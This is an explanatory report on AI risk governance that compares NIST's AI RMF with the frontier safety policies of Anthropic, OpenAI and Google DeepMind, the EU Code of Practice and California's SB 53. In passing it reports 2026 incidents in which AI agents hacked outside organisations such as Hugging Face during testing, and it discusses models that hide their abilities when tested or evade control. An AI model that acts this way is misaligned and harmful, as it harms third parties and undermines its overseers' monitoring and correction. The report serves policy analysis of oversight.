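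Ee and colleagues recommended a lifecycle framework for frontier AI that maps its activities to the AI RMF where possible. They also favoured moving safety work earlier, which software engineers call "shifting left". A crosswalk can borrow the lifecycle idea by adding a column for the stage at which the company does the work. Under Measure 1.1, the column would show whether a company tests during training or only before release.

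Their third approach starts from attackers' methods, as listed in the MITRE ATLAS database. They wanted to extend the database, which covers attacks on AI models, to include attacks that use AI models against other targets. The extended database could help a company check its security measures in detail, but it would cover only deliberate attackers, so it would not reveal a missing safeguard against a model that breaks its limits on its own.

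Other researchers have assessed company policies against a list of criteria instead of a single framework. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in AI and other high-risk industries.

### What the company frameworks contain

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. It has four thresholds, for AI systems that could:

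- significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapons;
- replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse;
- carry out sabotage, from a trusted position, that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely;
- fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large teams of top researchers, especially in AI itself.

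Anthropic lists two sets of safeguards for each threshold: its own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are mostly more demanding, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if other developers do not. This is the main change from the first version. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes that version as committing the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

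Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Each report covers the threats, test results, safeguards and remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. If the justification depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

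Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, so the safeguards must also be in place during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

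Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, uses Critical Capability Levels that cover misuse (for weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation), the acceleration of AI research, and models that might undermine human control. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching a level. Before release, it reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. Version 3.0 extended these reviews to some large internal deployments.

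METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, first published in 2024, compares these policies with those of other developers. Besides capability thresholds, the common elements include security for model weights, deployment safeguards, and conditions for halting deployment or development. The policies also commonly cover how hard testers should try to draw out a model's abilities, how often they should test, who is accountable, and how the company will update the policy.

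Most of these elements have some equivalent in the AI RMF. Thresholds fit under Map 1.5, testing under Measure 1.1 and the conditions for halting under Manage 1.1. None of METR's headings is about the people a model might harm or how they could complain.

### Revisions after the incidents of summer 2026

All three texts predate the incidents. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect three days before OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face, and Anthropic does not seem to have replaced it by early December.

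Anthropic has changed the policy's companion document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. One goal was to build an internal method for bypassing its chemical and biological weapons safeguards that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find weaknesses. Anthropic met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It had set the goal in February, so the goal was not a response to the summer's events.

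A broader update may follow. In November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on how well the company is following its policy, with new safety and security steps, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). It had already begun to change its practice. In its new monitoring system, classifiers flag suspicious activity and automated investigators examine the model's reasoning and use of tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that OpenAI designed the system to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Constantin put the monitoring's computing overhead at about 20%.

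In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still writing a framework to codify the practice. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from research to public release and also covered incident response and disclosure. Neither document appears to be a new version of the Preparedness Framework.

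OpenAI therefore now does some things that its main policy doesn't describe, and a crosswalk based on the April 2025 text will miss them. But a customer or an auditor can hold a company to a single dated document more easily than to a series of web posts.

### Eleven outcomes compared

The table grades the three frameworks against eleven NIST outcomes, using NIST's 2023 wording. It leaves out the companies' other policies.

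| NIST outcome | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.3: fit the effort to the risk tolerance | Partial: capabilities, not a risk tolerance, determine the safeguards | Partial: same gap | Partial: same gap |
| Govern 2.1: document roles and lines of communication | Partial: defines senior roles, but not who runs each test | Partial: defines the roles of advisers, leaders and the board committee | Partial: gives reviews to governance bodies |
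| Govern 2.3: executives take responsibility | Full: the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide | Full: leadership decides, with board oversight | Partial: governance bodies decide, with less detail on executives |
| Govern 4.3: enable testing, incident identification and information sharing | Partial: tests models and publishes reports, but has no incident process | Partial: mainly testing and reports | Partial: mainly testing, with some sharing with governments |
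| Map 1.5: determine and document risk tolerance | Partial: gives no acceptable probability | Partial: defines severe harm, but gives no acceptable probability | Partial: gives no acceptable probability |
| Map 5.1: estimate the likelihood and size of each impact | Partial: catastrophic risks only | Partial: severe harms only | Partial: severe harms only |
| Measure 1.1: choose measures and document what can't be measured | Partial: requires evidence on each threat, but names few tests in advance | Full: tests tracked capabilities and lists others for research | Partial: early-warning tests for each capability level |
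| Measure 3.2: consider how to track risks that are hard to measure | Full: regular Risk Reports that can rely on argument | Full: research categories, including sandbagging | Full: an exploratory approach to misalignment |
| Manage 1.1: decide whether the system meets its purposes and should proceed | Partial: covers only whether to proceed | Partial: same gap | Partial: same gap |
| Manage 2.4: be able to switch a system off | Absent: covers delays, but no shutdown process | Absent: covers halts to development and release | Absent: covers approval before release |
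| Manage 4.3: communicate and track incidents | Absent: reports on risks and breaches of policy | Absent: a later web page covers this | Absent: may alert governments to a dangerous model, but that is not an incident process |

The companies do best on tracking risks that are hard to measure, followed by executive responsibility. They do worst on what happens after something goes wrong, partly because of when and why they wrote the policies. The Seoul commitments were about thresholds and decisions to proceed. In 2024 the typical worry was a dangerous release, but the 2026 incidents happened during tests and training.

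The "absent" grades also exaggerate the gap. Anthropic says it handles the requirements of laws such as California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents. A second crosswalk that included those documents would probably improve Anthropic's grades for incidents.

Measure 3.2 gets three full grades mainly because NIST requires an organisation only to "consider" ways of tracking risks that it can't yet measure. A company could earn a full grade by discussing the subject once without reaching a conclusion. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) goes well beyond that on misalignment. It breaks the argument into eight claims, such as that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists reasons the argument might be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

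### Grading Map 1.5

Map 1.5 ("Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented") is one of the hardest rows to grade, because the companies write at length about unacceptable danger without stating how much risk they accept.

Three parts of Anthropic's policy could match it. The most obvious is the set of capability thresholds, but these describe what a model can do, and the same capability can produce very different levels of risk, as in the earlier example of a biological attack.

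The second candidate is closer because it describes a limit on added risk. For known types of weapons, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using or stealing the model. But "significantly" could mean a rise of 1% or 50%, and Anthropic expects to meet the standard without guaranteeing it.

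The third is the explanation in each Risk Report of why the benefits justify the risk. It documents how much risk Anthropic accepted, which is useful to outsiders. But the company writes it after it knows the test results. A risk tolerance should be set beforehand so that a bad result can't change it.

"Partial" is the fairest grade, with a note that the policy describes a limit but neither quantifies it nor fully commits the company to it. A more generous grader could combine the three passages and call the match full, or a stricter one could call it absent because the policy never specifies an amount of risk.

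OpenAI gets the same grade for a different reason. Its framework defines the severity part of a risk threshold, in deaths and dollars, but not the likelihood. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the Safety Advisory Group and leadership judge what is sufficient. Google DeepMind links its capability levels to severe harm but also gives no acceptable probability.

The grades would change if the table used the Berkeley profile's guidance on Map 1.5 instead of NIST's sentence. All three companies would benefit because that guidance accepts thresholds stated in words. But the profile also recommends ruling out a substantial probability of severe outcomes, which Anthropic would find harder because its firmest commitments to delay depend on what its competitors are doing.

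### What each side lacks

The company frameworks are much more specific than NIST's guidance about dangerous capabilities. AI 600-1 advises developers to test whether a system could help with weapons, but it doesn't specify what result should worry them. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons describes the attacker (a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs) and the help that would matter (replacing one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists). A biosecurity expert could design a test from that description.

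Developers' safety frameworks also link the capability to a response. Once a model crosses Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, the company's plan includes classifiers that block dangerous answers, controls on who gets exemptions, bug bounties and stronger security. For the more dangerous thresholds, the company recommends security roughly equal to level 4 on the research organisation RAND's scale, which is meant to stop all but the most capable attackers. The AI RMF has no such link, so two companies could follow it and protect equally dangerous models very differently.

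NIST's action MS-2.6-007 doesn't specify how good the testers of a system's safeguards should be, whereas Anthropic's Roadmap goal on bug bounties sets a standard the company could fail to meet. Anthropic has described such goals as public targets rather than hard commitments, which makes them easier to set but also easier to abandon.

NIST covers many more kinds of harm than the three company frameworks do. Privacy, bias and environmental damage each have their own subcategory under Measure 2, while the company frameworks leave most of these harms out. Anthropic says it handles other concerns through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. One advantage of a narrow policy is that a board may pay more attention to a few catastrophic risks than to a long list of varied ones.

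Problems arise when a company or its customers treat the narrow policy as its whole system of risk management. Suppose a landlord uses a chatbot to screen tenants, and it rejects a woman because it has confused her with someone else. Under Measure 3.3, the organisation would have a way for her to report the mistake and appeal. Nothing in Anthropic's policy would help her, and the incident would fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

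The NIST framework also includes routine work that is easy to neglect, such as training staff in risk management (Govern 2.2), keeping an inventory of AI systems (Govern 1.6) and planning for the failure of third-party systems (Govern 6.2). This work matters for catastrophic risks too. When Anthropic's evaluations turned out to be connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with a partner, the problem was ordinary coordination between organisations, which no capability threshold would have caught.

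The gap in internal accountability has narrowed, and Anthropic's provisions are more detailed than anything from NIST. Anthropic's 2024 policy directed staff complaints to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under version 3.4, staff can also take complaints to at least one executive who does not report to that officer, and a board member must be available to receive complaints about the officer. At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Reports, so they can notice if the public version omits something important.

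### Why a match does not prove equal protection

Two companies can have the same grade and very different limits. Anthropic and OpenAI both have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet Anthropic's is for the pace of progress to double, mainly because of automation. OpenAI's Critical threshold includes a sustained period in which new generations of models are developed five times as fast as in 2024.

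The difference is larger than it looks because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, better algorithms and more computing power together produce a ninefold gain in a year. At double the pace, a company would make two years of progress in one, so the gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. At five times the pace, it would be 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold. This comparison is rough because the two companies measure progress differently and OpenAI also has a lower High threshold. But a crosswalk with "research acceleration threshold: yes" in both columns would not show this difference.

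A threshold's meaning can also change while its entry in the table stays the same. Anthropic clarified its research threshold in April 2026 because readers could have taken "doubling" to refer to researchers' productivity. It revised the threshold again in July, and under the new wording it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress stayed constant because other sources of progress had slowed.

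Even when a threshold's wording is fixed, someone has to judge whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

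Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company based this conclusion on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had published a document saying that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's direction.

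Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report when the report covers a model that crosses the research threshold. It is unclear whether this duty applies if the company has met the threshold but none of its models has. METR's review shows that Anthropic will invite outside scrutiny anyway, but a crosswalk would record the duty as if its trigger were clear.

A full grade also doesn't show that a safeguard works. Anthropic reported in 2024 that some of its tests in the policy's first year had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, though it judged the resulting risk to be minimal. Anyone grading the policy would have seen a commitment to test and no sign of a problem. The yearly outside review that Anthropic now commissions might not find such a problem either, because it checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the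 results were good.

Several safeguards may also fail together. Ee and colleagues describe a 1961 accident in which a US bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one of them and the break-up of the aircraft made two others useless, so a single low-voltage switch prevented a nuclear explosion. A developer whose monitoring, shutdown controls and incident records all run on the same servers could similarly lose several safeguards at once, even if they fill many rows of the table.

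A company can learn more by working out what each document would have had it do in a real event. When Anthropic discovered that its models had breached three outside organisations, Manage 4.3 of the AI RMF would have called for it to tell those affected, but set no deadline. Anthropic's own policy would have required it to discuss the relevant risks in its next Risk Report, perhaps months later, but would not have specifically required it to contact the three organisations. Neither would have ensured a prompt warning, so the company would need to write that rule itself.

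## Comparison with the EU Code of Practice safety chapter

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets the kind of reporting deadline that the AI RMF and the developers' own policies lack. The chapter was written by independent experts appointed by the European Commission and published on 10 July 2025. It sets out ten commitments for companies whose models carry "systemic risk". The Code's two other chapters cover transparency and copyright.

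### The law behind the chapter

The Code is voluntary, but the underlying EU AI Act is binding. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as carrying systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, according to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

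Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, but a regulator can apply a computing threshold before anyone has tested the model. The AI RMF has no such threshold, so each company decides for itself whether to use the framework.

Article 55(1) of the Act requires companies that supply these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure, as summarised by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. For models released before 2 August 2025, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

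The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that show compliance by other means. But following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the Commission could still find that a signatory had broken the law.

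By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta has not signed (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*), and no Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, is on the list. Developers that have not signed still have the four duties if they offer a model with systemic risk in the EU.

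### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can request documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff.

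The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered security, external evaluation and monitoring after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

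In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

On 6 November the AI Office sent the two companies further questions. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, it asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. The commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, described investigations as a possible later step, so Euronews probably used the word loosely. The Commission does not appear to have fined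 a frontier developer or ordered one to change anything by early December.

The Commission may also lack the power to act on these incidents. Constantin reported that lawyers say the Act's research exemption covers testing, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Both companies signed the Code, which commits them to managing systemic risk during development as well as after release. But a voluntary commitment probably can't extend the Commission's power to fine beyond what the Act allows.

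### The ten commitments

1. **Framework:** The developer writes a safety and security framework, assesses it at least once a year after release, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework includes a forecast of when the developer's models will pass the highest risk tier they have reached so far.
2. **Risk identification:** The developer identifies the systemic risks of its model and writes scenarios of how each could cause harm.
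3. **Risk analysis:** It evaluates the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and continues monitoring after release.
4. **Risk acceptance:** It decides whether the risks are acceptable and whether to proceed.
5. **Safety mitigations:** It adds safeguards that can withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.
6. **Security mitigations:** It protects the model's weights against insiders and outside attackers. The outsiders include criminals comparable to a team of ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million.
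7. **Model Reports:** It sends the AI Office a report on each model, covering its risks, test results and safeguards.
8. **Responsibility:** It assigns responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the company, provides resources and promotes a healthy risk culture.
9. **Serious incidents:** It tracks, documents and reports them.
10. **Documentation:** It keeps technical records for at least ten years after release and publishes summaries of its framework and Model Reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

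A developer that already uses the AI RMF will recognise most of the Code's safety chapter. For example, Commitment 3 is close to Map 5.1 and Measure 1.1, and Commitment 4 combines Map 1.5 with Manage 1.1. The two approaches differ most in how much the company can decide for itself.

### Specified risks

Every signatory must assess four specified risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Manipulation here means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

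AI 600-1 covers weapons and hacking but has no entry for loss of control, which Samwald and colleagues define as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". They don't require evidence that this has already happened, and they invoke the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, whereas NIST left out speculative risks. The Berkeley profile covers all four dangers under Map 5.1, but a developer can choose how much attention to give each one.

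Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks, such as threats to privacy, the environment or democratic processes. A risk qualifies only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. A chatbot's wrongful rejection of a tenant would therefore rarely qualify, although NIST lists harmful bias as a risk of generative AI in general.

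### Risk acceptance criteria

Unlike AI 600-1, the Code covers the decision whether to proceed with a model. Under Measure 4.2, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable". Otherwise they have to add safeguards and assess the risks again, and may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The developer sets the criteria itself. For each of the four specified risks, it defines measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one the model has not reached. It also leaves a safety margin, because testers may have underestimated the model or users may find a way around its safeguards. The Berkeley profile gives similar advice on margins but lets a company describe its thresholds in words alone.

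The requirement for a measurable tier is hardest to meet for loss of control, because a model may hide its abilities when it detects a test. The chapter directs evaluators to minimise such deception with state-of-the-art techniques, but none is dependable yet.

The Code makes no exception for competition. Anthropic has signed the Code, so it would have to justify any exception like the one in its own policy when it submits its acceptance criteria to the AI Office.

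### Responsibility and risk culture

The Code is more specific than Govern 2.1 and 2.3 about who does what. Signatories divide the work into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, much as in the Three Lines of Defence.

A company is presumed to comply if it assigns responsibility for risk in the following way. A board committee oversees risk management, and an executive such as the head of research owns the risks. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them and "must not also be responsible" for research or product development. An audit chief or similar person reports to the board on whether the arrangement is adequate.

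Anthropic's 2024 arrangement would not have fitted this pattern, because its Responsible Scaling Officer was also chief science officer. That would not automatically have broken the Code, which allows other arrangements that suit a company's structure. Like the Berkeley profile, the Code does not give the chief risk officer a veto.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared the Code's measures on responsibility, resources and go/no-go decisions with the policies of eight developers, including Meta and DeepSeek. The Code can therefore serve as a benchmark even for companies that have not signed it.

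The chapter's indicators for risk culture include anonymous surveys that find staff are comfortable raising concerns, and the absence of retaliation against people who give the authorities information they have "reasonable grounds" to believe. That standard is far easier for an employee to meet than the one NIST suggests in AI 600-1. But the retaliation indicator would not clearly protect staff who talk to outside evaluators, as in the dispute over the dismissals at OpenAI.

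The AI Office has also launched a tool for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler. Employees who distrust their company's internal channels can use it to report directly to the regulator, an option that NIST's voluntary guidance can't create.

### External evaluation

Under AI 600-1, the testers can all be the company's own employees, and the Berkeley profile recommends independent audits only "as appropriate".

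Under the Code, both the developer's own team and independent external evaluators test the model. The developer gives the external evaluators enough time, information and access, including, as appropriate, access to a version with the fewest safeguards. According to the chapter, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. A developer can skip the external evaluation if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

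A developer can also skip the external evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model may be slightly more capable, provided the risk does not materially increase. These small capability gains could add up over several releases, so the AI Office should check how long ago outsiders last tested a model in the series.

An evaluator is independent if it has no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and is free to reach its own conclusions. A large consultancy that has other business with a developer might pass this test, because it could survive losing the contract. In their open letter, evaluators proposed a stricter rule that would ban other significant business with the developer.

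After release, the developer also gives outside evaluators free access for further research. It generally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Under Anthropic's embedded programme, by contrast, SecureBio needs the company's approval to publish.

### Incident reporting

Under the Code, the deadline for an initial report of a serious incident depends on what the model helped to cause:

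| Harm | Initial report to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or their escape | Within 5 days |
| A person's death | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | Within 15 days |

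The report also goes to national authorities where the law requires it. The developer sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The deadlines also apply when the developer suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was involved.

The reporting period begins when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July, nine days after the victim disclosed the attack. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that, according to Virkkunen, OpenAI and Anthropic had filed incident reports but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Better monitoring could solve that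 problem, which a shorter reporting deadline can't fix.

The Code's reports also go to authorities rather than victims, so a developer could meet the five-day deadline without telling the company whose systems its agents had entered. The October 2026 practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA give those victims priority, so a developer needs both documents. The Code doesn't require a separate report for a near miss, but a company may have to reassess its framework or update its Model Report after one.

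### A model close to a biological threshold

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer requires stronger safeguards for any model that raises novices' scores on planning a biological attack by at least 25 points. Its new model raises them by 21 points, with a confidence interval from 18 to 24. The company plans to connect the model next month to a tool that searches the biology literature.

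| Guidance | What the developer decides | What it records | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 600-1 | Whether 21 points is within its own risk tolerance, if it has set one | The test plan and results | The people who approve the release |
| Berkeley profile | Whether to proceed, after reviewing the other minimum steps | The result, the safeguards it considered and the reasons for its choice | Downstream developers, regulators, users and affected communities, as appropriate |
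| Code | Whether the risk is acceptable after a safety margin, and will remain so | A Model Report with its justification, test results and outside evaluations | The AI Office, and the public in summary where necessary |

A developer using AI 600-1 could reasonably release a model that scored 24 against a limit of 25, because nothing in the document requires a safety margin. NIST's suggested actions under Govern 2.1 would have the developer involve national security professionals, but those professionals might see the result only if the developer chose to show it to them.

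The Berkeley profile would make the developer consider the search tool more carefully, because connecting it to the model is a foreseeable use. A careful team would repeat the study with the tool before deciding. It would publish the overall result in a system card but might show only an auditor which steps of an attack the model helped with.

The Code requires a developer to act if the risk is acceptable now but will foreseeably "soon" cease to be. The model is already close to the threshold and the search tool could easily add four points, so the developer may have to act now. The developer could delay the tool, restrict the model to vetted laboratories or add the stronger safeguards early.

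The developer also needs outside evaluators, so a release planned for two weeks from now would probably slip unless those evaluators had already started. In its Model Report, the developer explains how large the safety margin is and what would invalidate its reasoning. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can see some of the model's answers. If adding the search tool later materially changes what the model can do, the developer has to finish a new assessment before release.

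However, the AI Office doesn't have to approve the model before release. The full report is due by the day of release, though a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version then and the rest up to 15 business days later. If officials then decided the release was reckless, they could demand changes to a closed service but could not recall published weights. Developers planning to publish weights should therefore send the full report well before release, even though the Code doesn't require it.

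### How the draft compared with industry practice

In *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025), Stelling, Yang and colleagues examined how far companies had already adopted the Code's third draft, which had 16 safety and security commitments. They searched public documents, including safety frameworks and model cards, from more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each measure.

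For most of the Code's measures, at least five companies had made relevant statements. This suggests that the drafters built largely on ideas the industry had already accepted, and it weakens the claim that the Code was foreign to how developers work.

The study is much weaker evidence of what companies actually did. A company can write that it values external testing but give its testers only two days to do it. Stelling and colleagues did not present their findings as a judgment on legal compliance, and a passage relevant to a measure may match only part of it. The final chapter also has ten commitments instead of 16, so the results don't apply to it exactly.

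CSET judged that the final chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". Many developers had published statements on risk tiers or outside testing, but the Code combines these separate statements into one process, with deadlines and records that a regulator can request.

### Whether companies should set their own criteria

Critics object that a developer can still choose how much risk the public bears. The Code sets no maximum probability of a catastrophe and no capability level at which a developer must stop. A developer under pressure could set its next tier just above what its new model can do. When that model's successor reached the tier, the developer could add a higher one and explain why the old one had been too cautious.

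Supporters can reply that the company no longer chooses its criteria in private. It has to justify them to the AI Office, keep its framework at least state of the art, and explain each revision in a dated changelog. A fixed number set by the EU would also have been hard to defend, because experts disagree widely about the probabilities.

The reply is persuasive only if officials challenge weak criteria. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) argued that the Code's success would depend on political will and the institutional capacity to enforce it. An evaluation unit of 36 people has to judge the work of companies with far more staff and computing power. The AI Office spent the first four months of enforcement mainly asking questions. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

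The AI Office could ask the company with the most lenient risk tier for biological weapons to explain the difference or tighten the tier, without setting a numerical risk threshold itself. It can identify that company because it receives every signatory's framework and chairs a taskforce of signatories. NIST has no comparable set of documents because nobody is required to send it a risk tolerance.

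### Whether the Code is too burdensome

Other critics think the Code demands too much. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Signatories also have a lot to write. For example, they update the Model Reports for their most capable models at least every six months and describe how they plan to develop each model over the next six months. Safety staff who spend time on these documents have less time for testing.

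The Code's safety chapter makes several concessions on reporting. Smaller companies can submit less detailed reports. A developer can write one report for several related models, refer to information it has already given the AI Office, and skip a six-monthly update if the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed. The level of detail should also be proportionate to the risk.

The complaint about workload is weakest for the largest developers. They already write system cards and risk reports, and their models are the most likely to cause large-scale harm. The worry about legal uncertainty is more serious, because the chapter often uses words such as "appropriate" and "state of the art", whose meaning will change as the science does. But refusing to sign doesn't remove the uncertainty, since Meta would still have to show that it complies with the law, which is even less detailed than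 the chapter.

### NIST outcomes outside the chapter

The chapter applies to models with systemic risk and not to the AI systems that companies build on them. Several NIST outcomes therefore have no full equivalent in it:

- **Govern 2.2:** The Code includes staff training on insider threats but not general training in AI risk.
- **Govern 3.1:** Evaluators need a mix of technical and subject expertise, but the Code doesn't call for diversity among the people who make decisions about risk.
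- **Govern 6.2:** The Code doesn't ask for a plan in case another company's software or AI system fails.
- **Map 3.1:** A developer doesn't have to document the benefits it expects from a system.
- **Measure 2.10 to 2.12:** The chapter covers privacy, bias and environmental damage only when the harm is systemic.
- **Measure 3.3:** User feedback is one suggested way to monitor a model, but nobody gets a right to appeal against a decision.
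- **Manage 2.4:** A developer may have to withdraw or recall a model, but the Code has no procedure for switching it off without harming the people who depend on it.

The last gap could matter in an emergency, so a developer should prepare the shutdown steps that NIST lists under Manage 2.4 before it needs to use Measure 4.2 of the Code.

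## How laws give the voluntary guidance force

The EU AI Act gives the Code of Practice legal backing, but no federal statute requires US frontier developers to follow the AI RMF. Several states have passed laws that give such guidance some legal effect. California requires the largest developers to publish how they use standards, and Texas offers a defence to companies that follow them. Illinois requires audits, and auditors need a standard to assess developers against.

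### California's disclosure law

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025. According to AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53* (2025), the act covers companies that train a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

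SB 53 defines catastrophic risk with numbers. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
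- evade the control of its developer or user.

This is more precise than the "large-scale risks" in AI 600-1. The limit is also far lower than the thousands of deaths or injuries in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so a developer that based its thresholds on that definition could overlook an attack that killed 200 people. But the single-incident rule excludes harm that accumulates, which the Berkeley profile includes.

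A large developer has to publish, implement and comply with a framework that covers ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using models inside the company. The first topic is how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

SB 53 does not name a specific standard, so the AI RMF is one of several that a developer could use. The developer only has to describe its approach to standards, and a sentence about considering NIST's guidance "where relevant" might be enough.

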